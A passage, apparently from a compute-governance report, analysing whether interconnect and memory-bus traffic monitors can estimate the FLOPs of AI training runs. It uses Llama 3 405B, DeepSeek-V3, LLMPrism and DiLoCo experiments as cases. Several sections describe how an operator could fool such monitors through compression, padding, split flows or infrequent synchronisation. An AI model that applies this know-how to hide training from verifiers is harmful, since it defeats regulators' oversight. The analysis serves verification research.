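Both directions fit into one statement. Let *W* be the combined bandwidth of the links and *t* the length of the period, so that a monitor can record any traffic *B* up to *W* × *t*. For each such *B*, a program can perform any number of FLOPs in the range

0 ≤ *F* ≤ *P* × (*t* − *B*/*W*).

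In such a program, the chip first exchanges meaningless data at full speed for *B*/*W* seconds. It then multiplies matrices that it has generated from a formula until it reaches *F*, and waits for the period to end.

The upper limit is the trivial bound, *P* × *t*, minus the operations the chip could have done during the transfers. It therefore falls as traffic rises, whereas a verifier would want a measure of computation to rise with traffic. The deduction applies only if the chip has to stop computing while data moves. NVIDIA says that the H100 can fully overlap computation with transfers, and running its links at full capacity would use less than a third of its HBM bandwidth. A verifier who knows nothing about the program can therefore safely conclude only that the number of operations is between 0 and *P* × *t*, whatever the traffic.

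The deduction would hardly matter in the example anyway, because loading the matrix and returning the last power over PCIe takes 0.27 seconds, about three millionths of a day. A day's traffic of 17.2 GB is consistent with any number of FLOPs from zero to 8.5 × 10¹⁹.

### How software changes the intensity

The hardware sets the peak rate, the bandwidth and the amount of memory. Beyond that, the ratio of operations to bytes depends on how the program is written, and it can change a great deal even when the inputs and outputs stay the same.

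The best-known case in AI is FlashAttention, a way of calculating attention that Dao, Fu and colleagues introduced in *FlashAttention* (2022). Attention is the part of a language model that relates each position in a text to the others. Every position has a query, a key and a value, each a list of *d* numbers. For a text with *N* positions, the chip multiplies the *N* × *d* matrix of queries by the transposed matrix of keys, which gives an *N* × *N* matrix of scores. The softmax function then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the chip multiplies these weights by the values.

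The standard program writes the scores to the HBM, reads them back to calculate the weights, then writes the weights to the HBM and reads them back. In the smallest version of GPT-2, *N* is 1,024 and *d* is 64, so the matrices of scores and weights are each 16 times as large as the matrix of queries.

FlashAttention keeps them on the compute chip. It loads a block of keys and values into on-chip memory, then goes through the queries block by block and adds each block's contribution to the output. The difficulty is softmax, which needs a whole row of scores before it can produce any final weights. FlashAttention gets around this by storing two numbers for each row, the largest score so far (*m*) and the sum of the exponentials of the scores after subtracting *m* (*ℓ*). When it combines two blocks, it calculates

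*m* = max(*m*₁, *m*₂) and *ℓ* = e^(*m*₁ − *m*) *ℓ*₁ + e^(*m*₂ − *m*) *ℓ*₂,

and rescales the partial output to match. The result is exact. In the backward pass of training, the program needs the weights again, and it recalculates them from the queries, the keys and the stored *m* and *ℓ*.

Dao and colleagues compared the two programs on an A100, the H100's predecessor, for a forward and backward pass with the dimensions of GPT-2 medium. The table gives the FLOPs as a multiple of the standard program's.

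| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 1 | 1.13 |
| HBM traffic | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Running time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |
| FLOPs per HBM byte | 1 | about 10 |

FlashAttention performs 13% more operations than standard attention, but it moves about a ninth of the data and finishes in less than a fifth of the time. The extra operations are recomputation, so they raise the hardware FLOPs but not the model FLOPs. These differences need not change the link traffic, because the queries, keys and values can stay in HBM throughout. A link monitor could record identical traffic for both programs, even though the chip performs about 6.4 times as many FLOPs per second with FlashAttention.

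FlashAttention also changes how intensity grows. Both programs perform a number of FLOPs proportional to *N*²*d*. For long texts, the standard program's HBM traffic is proportional to *N*², so its intensity depends only on *d*. Dao and colleagues prove that FlashAttention's traffic is proportional to *N*²*d*²/*S*, where *S* is now the size of the on-chip memory. Each block of keys and values fills a share of that memory, so the program makes about *Nd*/*S* passes over the queries, and each pass moves about *Nd* elements. Its intensity is therefore proportional to *S*/*d*, and a chip with more on-chip memory performs more operations per byte of HBM traffic.

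Programmers have kept rewriting the attention calculation. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), FlashAttention-2 divided the work more effectively among the chip's processors. FlashAttention-3 followed in 2024 with low-precision arithmetic, and *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) adapts the fourth version to 4-bit numbers. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) locates the bottleneck in the exponentials and in traffic to memory on the compute chip, neither of which a monitor outside that chip could measure. FlashAttention-4 reduces the delay from exponentials by calculating them with polynomials, so it does more ordinary arithmetic on the same data.

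Other changes reduce the arithmetic. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, remove one normalisation step from the main loop of the backward pass and skip some multiplications whose results the model would not use. Their version is 7.3% faster on average than FlashAttention-4. A verifier would have to measure the FLOPs per byte again after every such update, and would need to know which version the operator was running.

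### A monitor on the HBM bus

A monitor between the HBM and the compute chip might do better, since so much of the traffic runs there. The matrix bound applies there too, with a much smaller *S*. An H100's 50 MB cache holds 25 million BF16 elements, which gives a ceiling of 2,500 FLOPs per HBM byte. This would improve on the trivial bound when HBM traffic is below about 0.4 TB/s, or 12% of the available bandwidth.

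That ceiling is a little too low to be safe because, as Christ and colleagues point out, *S* has to include all the memory on the inner side of the boundary. The 132 streaming multiprocessors together have about 34 MB of fast memory. NVIDIA's *Hopper Tuning Guide* also lists 65,536 32-bit registers for each one. These small stores feed the arithmetic circuits directly and add about 34 MB more. This brings *S* to about 120 MB and raises the ceiling to 3,900 FLOPs per byte, so the bound helps only below about 0.26 TB/s.

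This monitor would detect the computation on the resident matrix. With 120 MB of memory inside the boundary, each product of two 65,536-row matrices has to move at least 145 GB over the HBM bus. If the chip finishes each product before starting the next, a day at peak requires about 22 petabytes of bus traffic, compared with 17.2 GB on the links. The fixed allowance also shrinks from 24 seconds of work to between one and two milliseconds, so a verifier could get a meaningful operation count for each second of a long product.

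Building such a monitor would be harder than tapping a link because the HBM sits inside the sealed package. The monitor would have to come from the company that makes the memory or the chip. Petrie and Aarne consider putting a guarantee processor in the HBM, where it could treat the compute chip as a black box. They note that this processor would have to keep up with much more traffic than a monitor on the links.

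It would still not produce a general upper bound, because the operator can do the same with a smaller matrix. One with 2,048 rows takes up 8.4 MB in BF16, so the cache has room for *A*, its latest power and the next one. The program can keep computing powers indefinitely without accessing the HBM.

Loops that run in registers need even less traffic. Christ and colleagues give the example of a program that loads a list of numbers and repeatedly applies the same function to each one. The traffic is one read and one write per number, however many times the loop repeats. The H100's tensor cores can work this way. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) tests tensor-core instructions on the H800, a close relative of the H100, including versions that take one matrix from registers and the other from the multiprocessor's own memory.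 Even the older type of instruction, which makes poor use of these tensor cores, averaged 62.9% of the theoretical peak. At that rate, a loop on an H100 would perform 5.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs a day with almost no HBM traffic.

These programs are contrived, but ordinary attention can also exceed the ceiling. Suppose a chip calculates attention for *N* = 32,768 positions with *d* = 128, which is within the range Stashuk and colleagues test. The keys and values for one attention head (one of several copies of the calculation that run in parallel) take up about 17 MB and fit in the H100's cache. The chip then needs to move only the queries, keys, values and outputs, or 8*Nd* bytes, while it performs 4*N*²*d* FLOPs. The ratio is *N*/2, or about 16,000 FLOPs per HBM byte, four times the ceiling for a single matrix product. As with the matrix powers, the ratio is high because the chip computes and discards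 the intermediate results, here the scores and weights, without moving them across the boundary.

Moving the monitor further inward repeats the problem on a smaller scale as long as there is still memory inside the monitored boundary. The exception is a monitor at the input of the arithmetic circuits. Each tensor-core instruction multiplies blocks of a fixed size, so counting instructions there would give the number of operations directly, but a device that can count them is a performance counter and makes measuring traffic unnecessary. Outside the chip, the verifier would have to measure something the arithmetic must use, such as power, or find out what kind of program the operator is running.

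## Pretraining a language model across thousands of accelerators

Pretraining is the first stage of making a language model, when the model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its traffic is regular, unlike that of the programs in the last section. The model is too large for one accelerator, so the accelerators exchange data at fixed points in every training step, and the size of each exchange depends on a few settings. A verifier who knows those settings can estimate FLOPs from bytes fairly accurately, but the operator chooses the settings and may not disclose them.

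### The Llama 3 405B run

Meta released Llama 3 405B in 2024 and published how it had divided the training work and connected the accelerators. Developers have since trained larger models, but *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that reports on leading models often omit these details.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a model with 405 billion parameters (weights) in 126 layers. The model processes text as tokens, fragments of about four characters each, and represents each token internally as a list of 16,384 numbers. The length of that list is the hidden width, *h*.

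In each step of the main configuration, 16,384 H100s processed about 16.8 million tokens (2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens) and then updated the weights. Each GPU averaged 400 TFLOP/s, an MFU of 41%. Training needed so many GPUs partly for their memory. According to Meta's *Scheduling and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* (2024), the model and its intermediate results require more than 700 TB, the capacity of about 9,000 H100s.

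Meta divided the work in three ways at once. Eight GPUs shared each layer (tensor parallelism), 16 such groups held different layers (pipeline parallelism), and 128 copies of this arrangement worked on different text (data parallelism). The total was 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 GPUs.

The total number of FLOPs is nearly the same however the GPUs divide the work. The forward pass takes 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes 4, because each matrix product in the forward pass requires two more of the same size, one to compute the gradient passed to the previous layer and one to compute the gradient of the weights. Training therefore takes 6 FLOPs per parameter per token.

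### Data parallelism

Each of the 128 copies, or replicas, computes its own gradients, which determine how each weight should change. The replicas then have to combine their gradients to keep their weights identical.

*Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie et al., 2025) describes two exchanges per step. In the first, a reduce-scatter, the 128 GPUs that hold the same part of the model add up their gradients, and each GPU receives the total for one 128th of that part, which it uses to update the corresponding weights. In the second, an all-gather, the GPUs send each other the updated weights.

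With the usual methods, a GPU sends almost one number per parameter in each exchange and receives as many. Meta sent gradients in a 32-bit format and weights in BF16, so each parameter accounts for 6 bytes out and 6 bytes in. If *b* is the number of tokens a replica processes per step and *c* the number of bytes exchanged per parameter, then

FLOPs per link byte = 6*b*/*c*.

The size of the model cancels out. A GPU that holds twice as many parameters does twice the arithmetic and exchanges twice the data.

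Each Llama replica processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, so *b* was 131,072. With *c* at 12, the ratio is about 66,000 FLOPs per link byte, or 131,000 if the monitor counts only the bytes a GPU sends. Each GPU held about 3.2 billion parameters and exchanged about 38 GB per step in this way.

The ratio depends heavily on the number of replicas. Meta also trained the model on 8,192 GPUs with the same 16.8 million tokens per step. With 64 replicas instead of 128, each one processed twice as many tokens between exchanges, which doubles the ratio to 131,000. With two replicas, on 256 GPUs, the ratio would be about 8.4 million. Training that synchronises rarely can raise it further.

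### Tensor parallelism

In tensor parallelism, the eight GPUs in a server each hold a slice of every weight matrix. Each GPU calculates part of a result, and the group must combine the parts before the next calculation starts. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) counts four such combinations per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

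Each combination is equivalent to a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather. If *t* is now the number of GPUs in the group, each GPU sends 2*h*(*t* − 1)/*t* numbers per token. For four combinations in BF16, each GPU sends 16*h*(*t* − 1)/*t* bytes per token.

A standard layer has about 12*h*² parameters. Each GPU holds 12*h*²/*t* of them and performs 72*h*²/*t* FLOPs per token, so

FLOPs per byte sent = (72*h*²/*t*) ÷ (16*h*(*t* − 1)/*t*) = 4.5*h*/(*t* − 1).

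For Llama, with *h* at 16,384 and *t* at 8, the ratio is about 10,500. A monitor that counts both directions records twice as many bytes, which halves the ratio to 2.25*h*/(*t* − 1), or about 5,300. Llama's layers have 11.9*h*² parameters each, slightly fewer than the standard formula assumes, which lowers the ratio to 5,200.

Here the batch size cancels out, leaving the model's width, *h*. A layer's arithmetic grows with the square of *h*, but its traffic grows only in proportion to *h*.

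Each GPU exchanged about 474 GB per step for tensor parallelism, more than 12 times its data-parallel traffic. All of it went over NVLink inside the server, so a monitor in the network cards would have missed it. The true figure may be higher. Chu and colleagues note that sequence parallelism, a common memory-saving addition, increases communication.

### Pipeline parallelism and the total

Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different GPUs. When a GPU finishes its layer for a small portion of the batch (a micro-batch), it sends the output to the GPU that holds the next layer. In the backward pass, gradients travel the other way.

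In the simplest arrangement, each GPU would hold a share of about eight consecutive layers. Meta instead gave each GPU single layers from eight places in the model, so every micro-batch passed through the 16 groups eight times. This interleaving reduces the time GPUs spend waiting, but Narayanan and colleagues point out that it multiplies the traffic by the number of separate pieces each GPU holds.

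For each token and layer, a GPU receives *h*/*t* numbers and sends as many in the forward pass, and does the same in the backward pass. In BF16 that is 8*h*/*t* bytes, so the ratio is 9*h*, or about 147,000 FLOPs per link byte. With consecutive layers, the ratio would be eight times higher. This assumes that the eight GPUs in a server each send an eighth of the output, as Narayanan and colleagues recommend. If each sent the whole output, the ratio would fall to about 18,000.

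| | What each GPU exchanges | When | Link traffic per GPU per step | FLOPs per link byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results within a layer | Four times per layer for every micro-batch | 474 GB | 5,200 |
| Pipeline parallelism | Outputs of a layer and their gradients | Whenever a micro-batch moves to another layer | 17 GB | 146,000 |
| Data parallelism | Gradients and updated weights | Once per step | 38 GB | 66,000 |
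| All three | | | 529 GB | 4,700 |

The combined ratio is lower than any of the individual ratios because it divides the same arithmetic by the total bytes. Other traffic adds little, since the training text for one replica comes to less than a megabyte per step and saving a GPU's share of the model takes at most 4 GB.

These figures fit Meta's published totals. Each GPU performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per step, which takes 6.2 seconds at 400 TFLOP/s, so its links carry 85 GB/s on average. Meta's published total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ training FLOPs is about 930,000 such steps. Over the whole run, monitors on all 16,384 GPUs would count about 8 × 10²¹ bytes, and multiplying by 4,700 FLOPs per byte gives the same total. This only confirms that the arithmetic is consistent, since the traffic is calculated from the settings, not measured.

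### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose a verifier can isolate the data-parallel traffic in the Llama run but has to guess the settings behind it. The table shows the effect of getting one setting wrong. The correct ratio is 66,000.

| Wrong assumption | Ratio the verifier would use | Error in the FLOP estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Each replica processes 262,144 tokens per step | 131,000 | Twice the true figure |
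| Gradients travel in 16 bits | 98,000 | 50% too high |
| GPUs collect the weights a second time for the backward pass | 49,000 | 25% too low |
| GPUs repeat the whole forward pass | 87,000 | 33% too high |

Only the third error falls within the 30% margin that the EU allows. A verifier who made all three of the other errors would overestimate the FLOPs by a factor of four.

**Batch size.** The number of tokens per replica, *b*, is easy to misread even from published settings. For a later stage of training on sequences of 131,072 tokens, Meta lists data parallelism of 8, with 16 GPUs sharing each sequence. The correct value of *b* is 131,072 because these GPUs also take part in the exchange of gradients and weights, as Chu and colleagues explain. Data parallelism of 8 alone suggests 2.1 million tokens per replica, which would make the estimate 16 times too high.

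**Number format.** Compression can make a larger difference than the choice between 16 and 32 bits. *Demystifying the Communication Characteristics for Distributed Transformer Models* (2024) describes ZeRO++, a method that converts weights and gradients to smaller formats before sending them. If both were sent in 8 bits, *c* would fall from 12 to 4, and the true ratio would be three times what a verifier would assume if they expected Meta's formats.

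**Sharding.** To save memory, the replicas can divide data that each would otherwise store in full. *ZeRO* (2019) shows that dividing the gradients and the optimizer's records (running averages that guide the updates) leaves data-parallel traffic unchanged. Dividing the weights as well adds traffic, because each GPU has to collect the missing weights before using them. The usual estimate is 1.5 times the original traffic, though it would be 1.33 times with Meta's 32-bit gradients.

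The increase can be much larger when sharding is combined with a pipeline. If the GPUs discarded the collected weights after each of Llama's 16 micro-batches and collected them again for the backward pass, *c* would rise from 12 to 136. A verifier who assumed 12 would overestimate the FLOPs by a factor of about 11.

Meta considered sharding the weights instead of using a pipeline, but rejected the idea after a similar calculation. Chu and colleagues estimate that each GPU would perform about 8,000 FLOPs per byte of network communication in the forward pass. An H100 with a 50 GB/s network connection needs about 20,000 FLOPs per byte to stay busy, so the GPUs would have spent much of their time waiting for the network.

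Narayanan and colleagues measured how much such waiting can slow training. They trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 1,536 A100s in two ways. Each GPU averaged 44 TFLOP/s with sharded weights and no tensor or pipeline parallelism, and 141 TFLOP/s with their own combination of parallelism methods, which sent less data between servers. A verifier who took heavier network traffic as a sign of more computation would have ranked the two runs in the wrong order.

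Recomputing the whole forward pass adds a third to the hardware FLOPs but leaves data-parallel traffic unchanged. In tensor parallelism it can also repeat communication, which increases that traffic by half. Meta avoided recomputation in its main configuration, but many operators use it at least in part. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a model of machine-learning infrastructure, cites a run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips that achieved 57.8% utilisation in hardware FLOPs but 46.2% in model FLOPs, so the chips executed 25% more operations than the algorithm required.

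The figure of 6 FLOPs per parameter leaves out the attention scores, which take more arithmetic as the text gets longer. If each token attends to all the earlier ones, the scores add about 4% to Llama's arithmetic at 8,192 tokens and can add about two-thirds at 131,072. But Llama's tokens attend only to others in the same document, so a sequence of many short documents needs far less arithmetic than one long document.

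This makes GPUs with the same traffic do different amounts of work. In a long-context job on about 8,000 GPUs, Chu and colleagues found that the slowest GPU spent 1.44 times as long computing as the fastest, entirely because of attention. The GPUs that share a sequence exchange all of its keys and values regardless of where the documents begin and end, so a monitor could not detect the difference by counting bytes.

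A verifier using tensor-parallel traffic needs *h*, *t* and the number format instead. The group size *t* may well change as chips gain memory. In experiments on about 2,000 GPUs, Chu and colleagues found that reducing *t* from 8 to 4 made training roughly 10% faster but required more memory per GPU. The same reduction would raise Llama's tensor-parallel ratio from 5,200 to about 12,000.

### Mixture-of-experts models

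Llama 3 405B is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many newer models use a mixture of experts instead. In most layers, a small router selects a few blocks of weights, called experts, to process each token. The model's total parameters determine how much memory it needs, while its active parameters, those used for a given token, determine most of the arithmetic.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Each of its expert layers has one expert that every token uses and 256 others, of which each token uses 8. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) puts the model's training compute at 250 billion FLOPs per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3 405B, although DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters in total.

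A verifier who mistook DeepSeek-V3 for a dense model would calculate about 4,000 billion FLOPs per token, 16 times the true number. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens, so the mistake would raise the estimated total from about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, which is correct, to 6 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

DeepSeek's measured speed is a better check than Llama's totals. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports a step time of 19.9 seconds. Each step covers 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so at 250 billion FLOPs per token, each GPU must average 385 TFLOP/s. DeepSeek reports the same figure when it counts only the attention scores the model needs. Counting the whole matrix of scores, as some software does, gives 432 TFLOP/s for the same run. A verifier and an operator could therefore disagree by 12% without either making an error.

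Experts also change the ratio of arithmetic to data-parallel traffic, because an expert's gradients take up the same number of bytes however many tokens it processed. If each replica holds one copy of every expert, the ratio is 6*b*/*c* multiplied by the active share of the parameters (5.5% for DeepSeek-V3).

Real layouts are more complicated, because operators often keep more copies of the attention weights than of the experts. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) lists separate tensor- and data-parallel settings for attention and for the experts, so a verifier would need both sets. The batch size can also change during a run. DeepSeek raised it fivefold over the first 469 billion tokens.

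The largest flow in DeepSeek-V3's training probably comes from expert parallelism, which places different experts on different GPUs. For each token, a GPU sends a list of 7,168 numbers to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts, then receives their results. DeepSeek sends the list in an 8-bit format and the results in BF16. The backward pass has a similar exchange, so each copy of a token accounts for about 43,000 bytes of traffic per layer.

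DeepSeek limits each token to four servers. The network carries one copy to each server, and NVLink then passes copies to as many as eight GPUs. With all 12 transfers counted at both the sending and the receiving GPU, the 58 expert layers generate about 60 MB of link traffic per token. That is about 4,200 FLOPs per link byte, close to Llama's 4,700. The similarity is a coincidence, because tensor parallelism produced most of Llama's traffic and DeepSeek avoided it.

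The ratio would change with the routing. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calculates that each token could use 13 experts instead of 8 with the same amount of communication, because the additional experts would be on servers that already receive the token. The arithmetic would increase by about 30%, but a monitor in the network cards would count the same bytes.

Some operators keep all expert traffic within a node. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) describes a 220-billion-parameter model, with 10 billion active parameters, trained on an American supercomputer. Each layer's experts were spread over the 12 GPU tiles in one node, so only other kinds of traffic had to travel between nodes.

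### Inferring the settings from network flows

A verifier might be able to work out some of these settings from the traffic. Cloud companies have a reason to try, because they often have to find out why a customer's training job is slow without knowing how the customer set it up. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for doing this, which has been in use on a large commercial training platform since October 2024.

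LLMPrism uses records that network switches already collect. Each record gives the start time, duration and size of a flow of data, along with its source, its destination and the switches it passed through. The system does not need the contents of the traffic or any software on the customer's machines. It works in three stages:

1. It groups GPUs that communicate with one another, then merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers. Each merged group is one training job.
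2. It divides each pair's flows into training steps by looking for sudden changes in the gaps between them. If a pair's flows within a step are usually all the same size, it labels the pair as pipeline-parallel. Otherwise it labels the pair as data-parallel. It then corrects some labels using the rule that if A and B are data-parallel partners, and so are B and C, then A and C must be too.
3. It marks the end of each step where a burst of data-parallel traffic ends, and treats the gaps between communications as computing time.

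LLMPrism found 19 training jobs on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs from one minute of records, and the teams running those jobs confirmed the result. In five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, it labelled every communicating pair correctly from one minute of data. Without the final correction, accuracy was 96% with one minute of data and 99.6% with ten. For one 1,024-GPU job, Jiang and colleagues compared the reconstructed timeline with logs from the training software and found an error of at most 0.3%.

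The system made its inferences without the operators' help, though some operators helped to test it. Jiang and colleagues could not see outside customers' settings, so they checked the results against jobs run by internal teams. None of these teams was trying to hide anything, and every test job trained a language model.

LLMPrism also does not estimate FLOPs. Its timeline shows when a GPU could have been computing, but not how much it computed. Tensor-parallel traffic stays inside the servers, where the switches can't record it. The system infers which GPUs belong together from the cluster's physical layout, which a cloud company knows but an outside verifier might have to inspect.

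Even so, a verifier can infer much more from flows separated by type than from a total byte count. In the Llama run, dividing the 38 GB of data-parallel traffic by *c* gives the number of parameters on each GPU, and multiplying that by the 128 GPUs in a replica gives the size of the model. If the verifier also knows that the pipeline has 128 stages of about one layer each, the formula for the size of a layer gives a hidden width of about 16,200, within 1% of the true value.

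The verifier can then calculate the number of tokens from the 17 GB of pipeline traffic, because each token accounts for a known number of bytes per layer. Six times the number of tokens times the number of parameters is the FLOP count, again to within about 1%. The verifier would still have to know the number formats, the sharding scheme, the size of the tensor-parallel group and the number of layers in each pipeline stage.

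Some of these are easier to guess than others. Given Llama 3 405B and Meta's cluster, the optimiser in *MLSYSIM* chose the same tensor, pipeline and data parallelism as Meta's main configuration. An operator who wants to train efficiently has a limited number of good options, which narrows the verifier's search.

A verifier could also ask the operator to declare the settings, then check them against the traffic. Avesani and colleagues show how to calculate the expected traffic from a model's design and training configuration. For the Llama run, the expected traffic from each GPU would be 38 GB of data-parallel traffic and 17 GB of pipeline traffic every 6.2 seconds. If the operator declared half the true number of tokens per step, the pipeline traffic would be twice as high as expected, and the operator would have to explain the difference.

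But an operator could make the traffic match a false declaration. Compressing the pipeline traffic from 16 bits per value to 8 would halve it and hide the extra tokens, if the training still worked well enough in that format. Adding meaningless data would make a run look larger. Splitting pipeline transfers into flows of different sizes would break the rule that LLMPrism uses to recognise them. To rule out such tricks, a verifier would need to examine the contents of the traffic or rerun part of the declared work.

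## An experiment with limits on traffic between servers

Copies of a model have to exchange gradients when they train together, but they can work separately when they answer users' questions. A verifier who cannot convert bytes of traffic into FLOPs might therefore still use the byte count to distinguish training from inference, the running of a finished model. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a small prototype to test this.

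### Two servers and four GPUs

The prototype ran on two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100s. The GPUs in a server exchanged data over PCIe at about 32 GB/s in each direction. The servers were joined by a single 100-gigabit Ethernet link, which can carry 12.5 GB/s each way.

A program on each server read the network counters and sent the readings to a database every 15 seconds. Most of the graphs show averages over five minutes, or about 20 readings. Training traffic comes in bursts that last milliseconds, so it appears in the graphs as a steady flow.

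For the training tests, Sarbakysh and Moskvin continued training two existing language models, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and a small mixture-of-experts model. Both runs sharded the weights across all four GPUs, so both weights and gradients crossed between the servers at every step. The inference tests used three other models to generate text, images and five-second videos.

| Workload | Traffic between servers |
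|---|---|
| Training, either model | 2–3 GB/s |
| Writing text | about 10 KB/s |
| Generating images | bursts of up to about 700 KB/s |
| Generating video | below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |
| Loading a model before inference | briefly above 1 MB/s |

Training produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic as generating text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin set one alert for traffic above 1 MB/s and another for more than 2 GB in an hour, an average of about 0.56 MB/s. They also propose that the network enforce a hard limit of 1 MB/s.

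Image generation came close to that limit with only one request every two seconds, so a busier server could exceed it without training anything. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend adjusting the limit to each operator's normal work.

Loading a model needs an exception to the traffic limit. The text model, Llama 2 70B, is about 140 GB in a 16-bit format and would take 39 hours to load at 1 MB/s. A verifier could permit occasional large transfers, or require the operator to send the weights through a trusted server that checks them first.

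Sarbakysh and Moskvin also estimate the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model with 671 billion parameters. Its gradients are 1.34 TB in BF16, and each copy of the model has to send and receive that much in every training step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the traffic is more than 260 GB/s. For inference, they assume that each of 72 GPUs processes 10,000 tokens per second at two bytes per token, which comes to 1.4 MB/s in total.

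The gap between training and inference is again more than 100,000-fold. But 1.4 MB/s is above the prototype's limit, so a verifier would have to raise the limit for larger groups of GPUs.

### Training with rare synchronisation

An operator can reduce training traffic by synchronising less often. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) traces the idea to local SGD, in which each processor trains its own copy of a model for several steps before the copies are averaged. Douillard and colleagues developed it into DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) in 2023.

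In DiLoCo, each group of chips has a complete copy of the model and its own share of the training data. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. All *M* groups start from the same weights, *θ*.
2. Each group trains alone for *H* steps and arrives at its own weights, *θ*ₘ.
3. Each group calculates the difference *θ* − *θ*ₘ, and the groups average their differences.
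4. A second optimizer treats this average as a gradient and uses it to update *θ*. Every group then continues from the new weights.

The second optimizer uses momentum, so each update carries over part of the previous ones. Douillard and colleagues found that this produced much better models than simply averaging the weights.

Each synchronisation moves about as much data as an ordinary exchange of gradients but happens only once every *H* steps, so the ratio for data-parallel traffic changes from 6*b*/*c* to 6*Hb*/*c*. With the settings of the Llama 3 405B run and *H* at 500, the ratio would rise from 66,000 to 33 million FLOPs per link byte.

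Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the ordinary way and then with DiLoCo, synchronising every 500 steps. DiLoCo cut traffic between the servers from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. One synchronisation of this model in a 32-bit format moves 32 GB in each direction, so 100 GB is only enough for a few synchronisations.

If a verifier had measured the FLOPs per byte in the ordinary run and applied that ratio to the DiLoCo run, the estimate would be about a hundred times too low for the same amount of training. The operator could cause this error without changing the model, the data or the chips.

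The prototype's alerts still distinguished the DiLoCo run from inference, even though an estimate based on the byte count would have been far below the run's actual compute. The run's traffic came in regular spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s, with almost none between them, and the spikes were at least 15,000 times the average traffic for writing text.

The hundredfold error applies to a monitor between servers. Inside each server, the two GPUs kept exchanging weights and gradients over PCIe at every step, and a monitor on each GPU's own links would have counted that traffic. In the Llama 3 405B run, most of the traffic came from tensor parallelism inside the servers, so removing all the data-parallel traffic would raise the ratio for all links combined only from 4,700 to about 5,100 FLOPs per byte.

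A monitor on every link is thus much harder to mislead with DiLoCo, as long as the model needs several GPUs. If each group is a single accelerator, there is no training traffic within the group to count, and the ratio rises with *H*.

### How far the traffic can fall

Basic DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not peak traffic, because each synchronisation still sends the whole model at once. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the weights into fragments and synchronises them at different times. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) combines this with compression to train a one-billion-parameter model. Sending the model in fragments cut peak traffic to a third, with almost no change in the final training result.

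This would make the spikes in the prototype less obvious. At 2 GB/s, the ordinary run's 10 TB takes about 83 minutes to send. The DiLoCo run's 100 GB, spread evenly over the same period, would average 20 MB/s, which is still 20 times the limit of 1 MB/s. To stay below the limit, the operator would also have to send less data in total.

Other experiments have reduced traffic further. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compares methods for training a language model on two machines. It measures quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Ordinary training reached a perplexity of 34.13.

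| Method | Local steps between synchronisations | Total traffic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 128 | 94.0 GB | 35.35 |
| DiLoCo | 512 | 23.6 GB | 36.37 |
| Decoupled momentum | 128 | 6.7 GB | 35.48 |

The new method used about a fourteenth of the traffic of DiLoCo with the same interval and had nearly the same perplexity. On four machines the reduction was smaller, from 141 GB to 16.8 GB, and quality fell more.

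*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo and its variants cut communication by up to 500-fold for models with up to 10 billion parameters. It adds that researchers have mostly compared how well the models predict text, and less often how they perform on tasks after fine-tuning.

Some of the larger experiments show a drop in quality. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports training a 107-billion-parameter model over links of 1 gigabit per second. Ordinary training processed 10.4 tokens per second and DiLoCoX processed 3,728, a 357-fold improvement. But DiLoCoX had a higher loss (prediction error), 4.20 compared with 3.90 for ordinary training.

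Covenant-72B, a more recent model, seems to have avoided most of that overhead. According to Rahman, its developers compressed the data they exchanged by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality, and the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing.

If the same compression worked on the prototype's DiLoCo run, the 100 GB would shrink to about 0.7 GB. That would average 0.14 MB/s over 83 minutes, which is below both alert thresholds and the bursts from image generation. A FLOP estimate calibrated on ordinary training would then be about 15,000 times too low.

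Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that their mechanism withstands DiLoCo, but they tested it against only the basic version. They acknowledge not knowing whether a dangerous training run could work with much less traffic.

### Slowing training down

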